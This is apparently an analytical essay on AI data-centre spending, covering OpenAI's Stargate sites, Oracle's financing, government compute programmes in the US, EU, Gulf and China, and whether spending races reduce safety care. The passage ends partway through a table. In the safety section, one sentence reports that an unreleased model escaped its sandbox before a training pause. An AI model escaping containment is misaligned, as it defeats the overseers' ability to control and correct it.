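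Estimates from satellite images have been too high before. In mid-April, Epoch AI thought that four buildings were running. Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational, the capacity of two buildings, and Epoch AI moved its estimated date for the other two to late May.

OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene from 1.2 GW to 2.1 GW (both figures include cooling) but dropped the expansion in March 2026. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI decided to put the capacity elsewhere. ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026) instead attributes the cut to financing difficulties and revised demand forecasts. It also reports that Stargate projects in Britain and Norway ran into trouble. Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW site, so the industry may not have lost any capacity.

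Epoch AI expected the first of ten buildings at the Shackelford County site to start operating in August 2027. It took the completion date from a state filing and added six months for installing and testing equipment. Oracle's latest statement suggests an earlier start, since the company expects the handover of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin racks there in "the coming weeks".

The New Mexico campus has had more serious problems. It will run on fuel cells that need natural gas, and in March 2026 the state's Land Office blocked a pipeline that would have supplied them. In July, ServerNews reported that SemiAnalysis thought gas supply could delay the campus by a year or two. In September, Oracle sent the developer a notice of force majeure, a contract clause that excuses a party from its obligations because of events outside its control. Wheatley (2026) explains in *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice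 to developer of New Mexico data center* that Oracle wanted to delay its payments if the campus missed its 2028 opening date, and was not trying to leave the deal. Oracle said the project was still on schedule.

The Ohio campus is the largest and the least certain. News reports often call it a 10-gigawatt campus, referring to the power generation planned for it. OpenAI signed a 20-year lease in August 2026 for about 8 GW of IT power. The first 0.8 GW should be available in 2028 and the rest by 2032. OpenAI did not use the name Stargate when it announced the lease. Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* reports that the plans include 9.2 GW of gas-fired power, but that the developer is so far seeking approval for only about 2 GW. The developer hopes to start building that plant in early 2027.

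### Oracle's contract and how Oracle pays for it

In July 2025, OpenAI and Oracle announced plans for 4.5 GW of Stargate capacity in addition to Abilene. Oracle's contract with OpenAI is worth $300 billion over five years, according to *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Moves To Silence Funding Doubts* (Scott, 2026). That averages $60 billion a year, one and a half times OpenAI's annualized revenue of $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI also has to pay its staff and other suppliers. The payments presumably start lower and rise as the sites open, but OpenAI still has to grow very quickly or keep raising money.

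Oracle has to buy the equipment before OpenAI pays to use it. In the autumn of 2025, Oracle expected capital spending of around $35 billion for its fiscal year to May 2026, according to CreditSights' *Oracle 2025 Analyst Meeting*. It actually spent $55.7 billion and raised $43 billion of debt, Sherwood News reports. In the following quarter, its capital spending was $28.5 billion, more than three times the amount a year earlier, and its free cash flow was −$5 billion.

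Investors have been nervous about this for most of the year. In February, Oracle announced that it would raise up to $50 billion and said it was "highly confident" that OpenAI could raise funds and meet its commitments. Its shares rose after the first statement and fell after the second (Roytburg, *Oracle said it was ‘highly confident in OpenAI’s ability to raise funds’*, 2026). In October, Oracle promised to raise no more than another $20 billion from the markets for its investments up to fiscal 2030. It raised nearly all of that within days by selling $9.9 billion of shares and $10.0 billion of bonds (EconoTimes, *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract*, 2026). The bonds pay between 7% and 8.65%, more than the 6.58% on the debt for Meta's Hyperion campus.

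On 20 November, Oracle said it had "secured all the funding we need" for the OpenAI contract and was the first hyperscaler to be fully funded for the current investment cycle. It added that any media reports to the contrary would be wrong. Dina (2026), in *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*, notes that Oracle did not specify which reports it meant. Oracle released the statement a minute after the stock market closed, and its shares rose up to 3.3% in after-hours trading.

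"Fully funded" here means that Oracle has arranged to pay for the equipment, not that it has all the cash. The plan relies partly on credit from suppliers and on hardware and advance payments from customers. In June, Oracle expected to spend about $70 billion of its own cash on capex in the current fiscal year, plus another $20–25 billion covered mostly by such advance payments, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Oracle does not expect positive free cash flow until the first half of 2028, and its target of more than $30 billion for the following fiscal year would be hard to reach if its largest customer could not pay.

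### Who loses if OpenAI's revenue falls short

OpenAI's shareholders would lose first, since they already cover its losses. Oracle would probably be next, because it owns the chips and has signed long leases on the buildings. If OpenAI's five-year term applies in New Mexico and OpenAI does not renew, Oracle will still owe 13 years of rent there. An analyst quoted by SiliconANGLE said Oracle had "too many eggs in the OpenAI basket". If Oracle could not pay either, the loss would pass to its lenders, the suppliers that gave it credit and the developers that own the buildings.

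How much Oracle would lose depends on why OpenAI fell short. If Anthropic had taken OpenAI's customers, Oracle might be able to rent the machines to Anthropic at a good price, but few companies would want them if demand for AI had disappointed everywhere. Stargate's lenders are therefore exposed mostly to the risk of weak demand for AI overall, and less to OpenAI losing a race.

In Ohio, Nvidia has taken on much of the risk. If OpenAI stops paying or becomes insolvent, SB Energy will try to find another tenant or a buyer. If the new lease or sale brings in less than a guaranteed minimum, Nvidia will generally make up the difference. OpenAI has agreed to reimburse Nvidia, but that promise would be worth little if OpenAI were insolvent. The guarantee covers the land, power and buildings for the first 4.25 GW, and Nvidia's payments cannot exceed $105 billion.

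The final terms differed considerably from earlier reports. Three weeks before the deal, SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (2026) described talks about a guarantee for a $250 billion loan, and a total cost that might exceed $500 billion including chips. Nvidia's exposure could still grow, because it has an option to extend its support to the other 3.75 GW.

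### What talk and contracts are worth as evidence

Economists call a statement cheap talk if it costs nothing to make and does not bind the speaker. The Stargate announcement came close to cheap talk, though breaking such a public promise would have damaged the partners' reputations. Cheap talk can still carry information when the speaker and the listener both gain if the listener believes it. OpenAI needed land and power, and people who had them wanted a large customer. The announcement clearly worked as a bid to attract suppliers. OpenAI invited companies to get in touch, published a formal request for proposals ten days later, and received more than 300 proposals from 30 states, Fortune (2025) reports.

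The Stargate announcement would have been less convincing as a warning to rivals. Google had good reason to doubt the $500 billion figure, because OpenAI would gain if Google believed it and built less, whether or not the money existed. In the earlier example of a firm that builds capacity to keep out a newcomer, the threat was credible because the firm had already paid for the capacity. The four large companies nearly tripled their annual spending between 2024 and 2026, so if the announcement was a warning, it did not work.

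A binding contract is better evidence than an announcement that a company means to build, because a bluffing company would have to pay for the contract. Suppose a company that means to build has an 80% chance of making a grand announcement, and a bluffing company has a 40% chance. The likelihood ratio is 2. For a binding contract, the chances might be 60% and 3%, a ratio of 20. But racing companies and optimistic companies both mean to build, so each might have a 60% chance of signing. The ratio between those two explanations is then 1, and the contract doesn't help distinguish them.

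Even finished buildings don't show why companies built them. Abilene proves that OpenAI and Oracle were serious, but they could have built it to keep up with Google or to serve ChatGPT's users.

Some of the contracts are also less binding than they look. OpenAI will start paying for the Ohio campus only as finished capacity becomes available, and the project still depends on permits and financing. Signing the lease therefore cost OpenAI little at first, though it may become very expensive after 2028. Oracle's bonds are a firmer commitment, since Oracle has to repay them whatever happens to the data centres. But Oracle is building for a customer, so its willingness to borrow at 8% is evidence of what it expects OpenAI to pay, not of why OpenAI wants the computers.

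### Rivals' plans and OpenAI's own growth

OpenAI wrote that it was leasing the Ohio capacity because of its long-term training needs and "growing demand for our products", and that it expected to use the capacity partly to "maintain our lead as the frontier AI research laboratory". The second reason suggests racing, since a lead exists only in relation to rivals, but it appeared in a public announcement meant to win support for the project.

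An internal memo may be more candid. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI executive Denise Dresser told employees that the company had secured computing faster than Anthropic and now had "a real structural advantage", according to Cleanview. This suggests that OpenAI values compute partly because Anthropic has less of it. But she explained the early purchases by saying that OpenAI "saw the exponential compute curve earlier", which describes foresight rather than a response to a rival. The memo was also meant to reassure staff while Anthropic was gaining ground.

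OpenAI's partners have paid heavily to build quickly. Crusoe's chief executive puts the cost of its data centres at $19.2 billion per gigawatt before chips, including the gas plants that spare them the wait for a grid connection. A typical grid-connected data centre costs $9–11 billion per gigawatt. The true premium is smaller than the $8–10 billion difference, because a campus with its own power plant buys less electricity.

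Paying that premium could make sense even without a rival. OpenAI's revenue is at most about $21 billion a year per gigawatt of computing, based on the 1.9 GW it had at the end of 2025; it has added more since. If each gigawatt costs OpenAI $10–15 billion a year, as Patel estimates for Anthropic, that leaves $6–11 billion a year before staff and other costs. On those figures, a premium of $8–10 billion would pay for itself if it got a campus running nine to 20 months sooner. Waits for a grid connection can be much longer than that, up to seven years in Northern Virginia. The calculation assumes that new computers would earn as much as existing ones, which is plausible only if customers are waiting.

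Uko (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers*, reported in September that both companies were looking for sites of just 20–30 MW to meet current demand while the giant campuses were unfinished. A site that size has less than 4% of Abilene's capacity. It would be of little use for training the largest models but adequate for answering users' questions, so customer demand explains the search more easily than a race for the best model does.

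The dropped expansion at Abilene is harder to interpret. In the same month, Amazon's campus for Anthropic in Indiana passed 1 GW, five times what Stargate had in operation. A company racing for capacity would have been reluctant to give up 900 MW beside a working campus, particularly if Microsoft could take it. The decision is evidence of ordinary motives if weaker demand forecasts were the reason, but it is weak evidence either way if OpenAI moved the capacity to other sites, as Epoch AI reports. OpenAI's lease in Ohio five months later, for almost nine times as much capacity, makes a general retreat unlikely.

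Stargate is no larger than one would expect from OpenAI's past growth. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents of compute at the end of 2025, and that amount had been growing fourfold a year. To keep up that rate, it would need about 27 million by the end of 2027. The seven sites that Epoch AI listed in April would provide about 20 million, and not until around the end of 2028. This comparison does not rule out a race, because OpenAI may have been growing so fast partly to stay ahead of Google and Anthropic.

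## Whether national computing programmes show states racing

Government officials talk about an AI race more freely than company executives do. In November 2025, President Trump created the Genesis Mission, an American programme to use AI in scientific research. He wrote in the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) that America was "in a race for global technology dominance" and compared the effort to the Manhattan Project. But governments spend far less on AI computing than companies do, and much of what they buy would do little to help them beat another country.

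### When a government is racing

A government is racing if it builds more, or sooner, than it would if other countries and their companies were not building. Public computing brings a country security, jobs and useful research as well as money, so a commercial loss does not show that the government overspent. Suppose a public data centre costs 60, earns 40 from its users and makes possible research worth another 30 to the country. The government should build it whether or not it has a rival.

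Some governments build computing capacity to avoid depending on foreign suppliers, and this motive is harder to classify. It is a response to what others have built, since Europe would have no reason to worry about depending on American cloud companies if they had never built anything. But a government that wants independence doesn't have to get ahead of anyone. If a country needs 30 units of computing at home to keep its hospitals, banks and armed forces running when foreign companies cut it off, it still needs 30 after those companies double their capacity. By contrast, a government that wants half as much computing as its rival has to double its own when the rival does.

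Domestic computing works like insurance against losing foreign supply. Suppose it costs a country €1 billion a year more than renting abroad, and losing the foreign supply would cost €50 billion. The extra cost is worth paying if the chance of that loss is above 2% a year.

A government may also want to give researchers and small companies computers that they could not otherwise afford. The three motives predict different programmes:

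| Motive | Size | Timing | Who may use the computers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overtaking a rival | Rises with the rival's capacity | As early as possible, even at a high price | A few leading developers and the armed forces |
| Avoiding dependence | Enough for essential needs | Before a feared cut-off | Domestic users, with limits on foreign control |
| Giving access | What researchers and small firms would use | As demand and budgets allow | Many users, at low or no cost |

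Timing is a weaker clue for governments than for companies. A government that wants to hurry may still have to wait for a legislature to approve the money, so it may be trying to race even if its progress is slow.

### The Genesis Mission

In July 2026 the federal government announced more than $5 billion in commitments to Genesis, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The four large American technology companies spend that much in about two and a half days. More than 15 agencies are contributing research grants, datasets and the use of laboratories, so only part of the $5 billion will pay for computers.

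It is also unclear how much of the money is new. Lockwood, a commentator on supercomputing, argues that the $320 million the Department of Energy put under the Genesis name in December 2025 was not new. It included $79 million for SciDAC, a scientific computing programme that has existed since 2001. He believes that another $293 million, announced in March 2026, came out of the budgets of other research offices, which then had to compete to win it back. Darío Gil, who leads Genesis, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). If Lockwood is right, the $613 million is not evidence of racing, because the government would have spent it on research anyway.

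The budget request for 2027 gives Lockwood's view some support. The White House asked for $1.2 billion to support seven AI supercomputers at two national laboratories, Argonne and Oak Ridge, and described the money as repurposed from a Biden-era infrastructure law. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) instead describes what is apparently the same $1.2 billion as a transfer from the department's Office of Science to a new office for AI and quantum computing. The request for the Office of Science fell by 13%, and its biological and environmental research would lose more than half its budget. The total request for the department's science offices rose by only 1.4%, to $8.38 billion.

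The House of Representatives' spending bill gave the new AI office no money. It gave the Office of Science, which also funds supercomputers, $8.53 billion, more than the president had requested for all the science offices combined. The House was therefore not rejecting AI, but legislators who thought the country was losing a race would probably have been keener to fund the office in charge of it.

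Lux, the first Genesis supercomputer, was running at Oak Ridge by November 2026, according to *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026). It is one of two machines in a $1 billion deal with the chip designer AMD, and it entered the TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers at number 14, according to *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Roach, 2026). Few AI companies submit their machines to that list, so the ranking is little help in comparing Lux with theirs.

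Lux has about 10,000 AI chips. Under the agreement described in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025), Argonne is due to get two more machines, Equinox with 10,000 chips and Solstice with 100,000. The department expected Equinox in 2026 but gave no date for Solstice, and Lockwood finds it unclear who is paying for Solstice or where it will be located. If each chip is equivalent to between two and two and a half H100s, the three machines together would have 240,000 to 300,000 H100-equivalents, no more than Colossus 1, the data centre that SpaceX rents to Anthropic.

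The Genesis consortium has more than 340 members, including 157 companies and 142 universities, according to *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026). *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (Department of Energy, 2026) reports that the October 2026 awards gave $159 million to 12 projects, on subjects such as fusion reactors, enzymes and geothermal reservoirs. The average award was $13 million, less than 3% of the computing cost of the largest training runs. Genesis looks like a programme for giving scientists access to AI. It also covers designing nuclear weapon components and tracing nuclear materials. The government certainly has rivals in mind there, but neither task requires a lead in general-purpose AI.

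Officials still present almost all of it as a race. When the energy secretary, Chris Wright, announced the Argonne machines, he said, "Winning the AI race requires new and creative partnerships". Like executives defending their companies' capex, he has something to gain from such language, because it is easier to persuade Congress to fund a race than to expand the budget for computational chemistry.

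### Federal land and permits

The American government can also speed up private construction at little cost to itself. In April 2025 it identified 16 federal sites that could hold AI data centres. The Department of Energy later chose four of them, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, to "help power the global AI race". President Trump also ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centres.

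At Van Nieuwerburgh's price of $41 billion per gigawatt, a one-gigawatt campus would cost private investors about eight times what the government has committed to Genesis. So a small public budget does not show that a government has little influence on the pace of building.

Federal sites have moved slowly, though. The Department of Energy asked companies for proposals for three of the four sites in September 2025, according to Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025). In July 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) chose a company, Amentum, to negotiate a lease for a one-gigawatt data centre at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. NNSA (2026) warned that this was not a final award and that the project still needed federal approvals. Getting from a list of sites to a negotiating partner had taken 15 months, whereas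 Crusoe built the first two Stargate buildings in Texas in about a year.

A government racing China would want faster permits, but so would one that wanted jobs, tax revenue and cheaper electricity. A willingness to give up something else for speed, such as environmental review or other uses of the power, would point to racing. The Savannah River plan includes about two gigawatts of its own generation, partly so that existing electricity customers do not have to pay for it. That condition protects voters' bills but slows the project somewhat.

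### The European Union's factories and gigafactories

The EU runs its computing programme through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), which pools money from the Union and participating countries. It has deployed 12 supercomputers and is overseeing 19 "AI factories", centres that give small companies and start-ups free help with AI. Its next step is to add much larger "AI gigafactories", and in *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) it invited consortia to build up to seven.

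The EU and national governments are offering up to €10 billion for AI gigafactories and hope to attract at least €20 billion of private investment, according to ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026). eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* reports that four of the projects could get up to €500 million each from the EU and three larger ones up to €1 billion each. The EU would therefore provide at most €5 billion, and national governments would have to provide the other half of the public money. At $1.16 to the euro, the full €30 billion is about $35 billion, which is what Meta alone spent on capex in the third quarter of 2026.

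Governments will buy computing time from the gigafactories rather than own them. They will do so as an "anchor customer", a large early buyer whose contract makes it easier for the owner to borrow. An earlier version of the plan required the consortium to find 66% of the capital and all the running costs. Lockwood described that version as closer to a subsidy for private business than to a traditional public supercomputer.

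No gigafactory exists yet. EuroHPC JU earlier told applicants that it planned to open the competition in February 2026 or later. It opened on 30 July, with a deadline of 12 November. EuroHPC JU has since extended the deadline to 3 December for one part and 4 February 2027 for the other because some countries needed more time to approve their budgets (*Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026). Winners will have 18 months to start operating, so the first sites will probably open in the second half of 2028 at the earliest. Most of the public money will come from the EU budget that starts in 2028.

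Each gigafactory must have at least three to four times as many advanced chips as Europe's most powerful AI factories. JUPITER, the large German supercomputer, has about 24,000, so each site would need at least 72,000 to 96,000, and all seven would need roughly 500,000 to 670,000. The chips will be newer and faster than H100s, so the seven sites might match or exceed the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI had at the end of 2025, but about three years later. A government trying to overtake American companies would need a much larger programme.

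EuroHPC JU's stated purposes are "strategic autonomy" and access for European researchers, public bodies and firms. Its rules fit both, since users must be resident in a participating country. KI Bundesverband (2026), a German association of AI companies, wants EuroHPC JU to go further and exclude any consortium that a non-European hyperscaler controls. The association's members would benefit commercially from that rule, but a government worried about dependence would also consider it.

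The autonomy would be incomplete because most of the chips will be American. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware for the consortia, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*. A European data centre full of Nvidia chips would keep working for its users if an American cloud company withdrew its services, but it would not protect Europe for long if the United States stopped selling new chips.

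### The Gulf

In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi within a planned five-gigawatt campus. G42, an Emirati AI company, is building the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. The first 200 MW was due in 2026. That same month Saudi Arabia launched Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Humain aimed to have 1.9 GW of data centres by 2030. State-linked investors back both projects, so public and private money are hard to separate.

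Neither project looks much like an attempt to overtake the United States, since both depend on American chips and American customers. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies building there. The Gulf states have cheap energy and plenty of capital, and they want to earn money from something other than oil. Renting data centres to foreigners is an ordinary investment for a country in that position. The two countries may be in commercial competition with each other for the same tenants.

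Their spending also depends on decisions in Washington. In November 2025 the American government authorised G42 and Humain to receive exports of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each. A Gulf company could not have bought ten times as many that year, whatever its budget.

### Britain, India, Japan and South Korea

Britain and India have mostly paid to give researchers and start-ups access to computing. Isambard-AI, a £225 million public supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips, has been fully running since July 2025, and researchers apply for time on it. In June 2025 the British government promised £1 billion to expand public AI computing twentyfold by 2030. In March 2024 India approved a five-year programme worth about $1.25 billion. It subsidises start-ups and researchers who rent chips from private providers, and by late 2025 about 38,000 chips were available for less than a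 dollar an hour each.

Japan's plan is much larger and focuses more on supply. In November 2024 the government proposed at least ¥10 trillion (about $65 billion) of public support for semiconductors and AI by 2030. Much of this is for making chips in Japan, which matters most to a country that fears losing access to foreign chips.

South Korea's goal does depend on rivals, because its president, Lee Jae-myung, wants the country to be one of the world's top three AI powers. If its competitors built more, South Korea would have to build more to keep its rank, but this is a race for third place. In October 2025 Nvidia announced that it would supply more than 260,000 chips to the country, around 50,000 for the government's programme and most of the rest for large companies such as Samsung and Hyundai. The companies, though, may have wanted the chips for their own factories and services.

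### China's public programmes

China's national computing network began in 2022 under the name "East Data, West Computing". It moves data processing from the crowded east to western regions with cheaper land and electricity, through eight regional hubs. Reuters reported that direct investment in the hubs had reached 43.5 billion yuan, about $6.1 billion, by mid-2024. The hubs handle ordinary cloud computing as well as AI.

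Reuters also reported in July 2025 that some of the newer data centres were using only 20–30% of their capacity, and that the government was planning a network to sell the surplus. Local governments had often built in remote places, with chips of different makes that are difficult to combine for training a large model, which helps explain why computers sat idle in a country short of AI chips. A central government that cared mainly about the frontier would have put the money into a few large clusters with the best chips it could get.

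In May 2024, China set up a state investment fund for semiconductors with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). In January 2025, it set up another, with 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion), to invest in AI companies. The funds will invest this capital over many years, so the figures don't show how much the state has spent.

The chip fund is the third of its kind. The first dates from 2014, and American export controls began to cover advanced AI chips in October 2022, so the Chinese government wanted to depend less on foreign chips long before it lost access to the best ones. The controls probably explain part of the increase in funding, since the third fund is about two and a half times as large as the first.

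### Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent

Companies do most of the spending in China too. In February 2025, Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. ByteDance, TikTok's unlisted owner, was reportedly planning about 160 billion yuan of capital spending for 2026.

The most recent figures are for Tencent, which owns WeChat. Its capital spending was 81.4 billion yuan (about $12 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, up 527% from a year earlier, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026). That was 39% of its revenue and turned its free cash flow negative, according to Telecompaper's *Tencent Q3 revenues rise 8%*. Tencent still spent only about a third as much as Meta.

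If Tencent kept spending at its third-quarter rate for a year, and Alibaba spent a third of its promised total, the three companies would together spend around $90 billion a year, about an eighth of the four American companies' forecast for 2026. The estimate is rough because Tencent described its recent payments as abnormally high, and the other two companies' plans are old and may have grown.

Tencent, like Amazon, is buying equipment now, even though its president, Martin Lau, expects prices to stay high in 2027 and fall substantially in 2028. He also expects computing efficiency to double every year, but that is less of a reason to wait because he meant getting more out of the same machines. Tencent may be hurrying because of Alibaba and ByteDance, because its customers are waiting, or because it fears that chips will become harder to get. It has plenty of competition at home. Its office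 assistant WorkBuddy has passed ten million daily users and ByteDance's rival product eight million, according to a headline beside Caixin's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026). A race between Tencent and ByteDance would raise China's total spending even if neither company were thinking about the United States.

### Public money and private totals

The table compares the programmes that pay mainly for AI computing or AI companies. It excludes Japan's plan and China's chip fund because so much of their money is for making semiconductors.

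| Programme | Public money | In dollars | What it has produced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genesis Mission | over $5 billion committed | $5 billion | Lux running, with about 10,000 chips |
| EU gigafactories | up to €10 billion planned | $11.6 billion | No sites chosen |
| China's computing hubs | 43.5 billion yuan invested by mid-2024 | $6.1 billion | Running, partly idle |
| China's AI fund | 60 billion yuan of capital | $8.2 billion | Stakes in companies |
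| India | 103.7 billion rupees approved | $1.25 billion | About 38,000 chips for rent by late 2025 |
| Britain | £1 billion promised | $1.35 billion | Isambard-AI running (funded earlier) |

These programmes come to about $34 billion over several years, less than 5% of what the four American companies expect to spend in 2026. Adding Japan's plan and China's chip fund would raise the total to around $146 billion, or 20% of the companies' expected spending for that year. Anyone who uses the world's AI spending as evidence of a race between states is therefore counting mostly private money, and companies have their own reasons to spend it.

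The comparison leaves out tax breaks, cheap land and loans from state banks, which could be especially important in China. It also leaves out military computing, where budgets are partly secret and rivalry between states is most likely.

### How export controls distort China's figures

Chinese companies can't buy all the chips they want, so their spending is a poor guide to their intentions. Suppose a Chinese company wants 100 units of computing. This would cost $100 million with American chips but $150 million with domestic chips, because the company would need more domestic chips to do the same work.

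| What the company can do | Capex | Computing it gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buy American chips freely | $100 million | 100 |
| Import only 20 units, with no alternative | $20 million | 20 |
| Import 20 units and rent 80 abroad | $20 million, plus rent | 100 |
| Import 20 units and buy 80 of domestic chips | $140 million | 100 |

The company wants the same amount of computing in every row, but its capex ranges from $20 million to $140 million. In the second and third rows, low capex does not reflect a lack of ambition. In the fourth, capex is higher than it would have been under free trade, although the company is no more ambitious and gets no more computing.

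The growth rate of Tencent's capital spending implies that the company spent only about 13 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2025, when its managers said that a chip shortage was holding spending down. The sixfold increase since then probably reflects better supply and higher prices as well as stronger demand, but the total does not show how much each contributed.

The route in the third row has recently become harder to use. Chinese AI companies had been renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, which avoided the controls because nobody shipped the chips to China. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*, published that month by the law firm Morrison Foerster. A Caixin headline described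 the overseas rental route as blocked.

If the rule works, it could raise Chinese capex. Rented chips count towards the overseas owner's capex, so a company that stops renting in Malaysia and buys domestic chips adds to China's capex even if it ends up with less computing. American officials might then cite the increase as proof that China was speeding up, when their own rule had caused it. Spending could instead fall if Chinese factories cannot make enough chips. Companies that expected the rule may also have bought early, which would have raised mid-2026 figures and would lower later ones.

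The controls seem to affect training more than everyday use. Lau said that Tencent's next model might take longer to release, but that domestic chips were fully capable of inference, or running a finished model for users. The Business Times reported in November that Moonshot, another Chinese developer, expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing. A Chinese company may therefore spend heavily on serving users simply because its chips can handle that work.

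### Whether China is racing or spreading AI at home

Many American officials and some researchers think that the United States and China are racing for the most capable AI. In 2017 the Chinese government set a goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, which means ranking ahead of other countries. Alibaba and DeepSeek have both spoken openly of building AI at or beyond human level, and the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones.

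For the United States, the export controls are better evidence of a race than the Genesis budget. They are not racing as defined here, because they slow a rival down without building anything. But they cost American chipmakers sales in one of their largest markets, and a government indifferent to its lead over China in computing would not have kept them for four years.

The other view is that the Chinese government mainly wants people and businesses to use AI widely. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 set adoption targets, including use of AI agents and smart devices by more than 70% of the population or market by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. It set no comparable target for the size of a training cluster. Chinese developers also release many of their best models for anyone to download, which spreads their use at home but also benefits foreign rivals. Lau described Tencent's new infrastructure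 as mainly for launching AI-based businesses.

China's scarce chips are also spread among at least five companies that each train their own models, whereas a state determined to reach the frontier first might have pooled them. In August 2025, Chinese authorities urged companies to avoid Nvidia's H20, a chip that the US government had just allowed back on sale in China. A government that mainly wanted to catch up quickly would have wanted every usable chip, so this suggests that China's government cared more about domestic suppliers or about the security risks it said the H20 posed.

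The focus on adoption may partly be a response to a chip shortage, since a country without enough chips for the largest training runs would sensibly concentrate on using smaller models well. It could also be a way to compete, if economic strength depends more on how many factories use AI than on who has the best model. But scarcity does not easily explain the H20 episode, and judging by public programmes, the adoption view fits the Chinese government better than the racing view. It fits the companies less well, because Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek are all still trying to build better models.

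The November rule may help show whether the two governments are racing. If it slows Chinese training, an American government that was spending mainly to stay ahead of China could ask for less in its next budget, while one that wanted computers for its scientists would ask for about the same. A Chinese government intent on competing at the frontier would move domestic chips from inference to training to make up for the lost overseas computing, even if that slowed services for users.

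## Whether a spending race implies less caution

Companies can race to build computing capacity without racing on safety, which means taking less care with AI models than they would without rivals. A company could hurry to open a data centre, fill it with customers' work and still test each new model for three months. Companies can also race on safety without adding capacity. Two companies that never bought another chip could both cut their testing from three months to one, each trying to release first.

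Care in releasing models also differs from care in developing them. A company that withholds a risky model while continuing to train its successor protects the public from the first model, but not from an accident during the successor's training.

### How spending could lead to haste

Debt gives a company's shareholders a reason to take risks, because lenders bear part of any loss. Suppose a developer can either release a model now, with a 75% chance of earning 100 and a 25% chance of an accident that leaves it with nothing, or test for several months, remove the danger and earn 80. Without debt, it should test, since releasing now would earn 75 on average. If it owes 60, testing leaves its shareholders 20, while releasing now gives them a 75% chance of 40, or 30 on average. In this example, shareholders do better from releasing now whenever the debt is above 20.

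Leases and computing contracts create the same pressure, because the payments fall due whether or not a model is ready. For OpenAI, the pressure should grow as its new data centres open and it has to start paying for them. If a developer shortened its tests as payments fell due, that would be evidence of this effect, but no public record of testing times seems detailed enough to show it.

A developer with idle machines might also start larger training runs than it would have paid full price for. Running a gigawatt of computers for a month uses about $50 million of electricity at the price assumed earlier, but paying for that much computing would cost roughly $0.8–1.3 billion on Patel's figures. This would matter mainly in a glut. Computing is scarce at present, so a larger training run takes machines away from paying customers.

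Data centres might also draw money and chips away from safety research, though the little evidence available points the other way. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August 2026, the month it leased the Ohio campus, OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety. But it did so after an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, so the episode is weak evidence of the company's normal priorities.

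More computing can also make development safer. If a developer always gives 5% of its compute to safety research and its total compute doubles every six months, safety research will have eight times as much compute after 18 months. A company with large financial reserves can also afford to delay a release. Alphabet, for example, is profitable enough that it could probably miss a release and still pay its debts easily. However, building computing capacity uses up those reserves, and OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to fund them.

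### Two firms under a shared risk of disaster

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model how rivalry could lead firms to develop a dangerous technology too far. Two firms advance at the same fixed speed, and each decides when to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is advancing, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk depends on how advanced the leader's technology is. Because the risk comes only from development, it disappears once both firms have stopped, and they keep earning from the technology they have built.

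A firm should continue as long as progress raises its profit faster than it adds risk. For example, it should continue if another month would raise all its future profits by 3% and carry a 2% chance of losing them.

When each firm sees immediately that the other has stopped, there is a lower and an upper limit on how far the technology advances. The lower limit is the point where a monopolist would stop, because the model assumes that a rival's progress never weakens a firm's incentive to advance. The upper limit is the point where a firm would stop if it wrongly believed its rival had stopped at the present level. Such a firm overestimates the profit from continuing. Once even that overestimated profit would not justify the risk, either firm can stop, knowing that the other will see this and then want to stop as well.

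One of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations shows roughly how far apart the limits are. A firm's profit is its market share times a prize that grows at 30% a year as its own technology advances. A firm one year ahead has 73% of the market. The rate of disaster starts at 20% a year and rises by about half each year.

| Who decides when to stop | Stops after | Chance of disaster by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
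| One owner of both firms | 1.0 years | 22% |
| A monopolist (lower limit) | 1.9 years | 44% |
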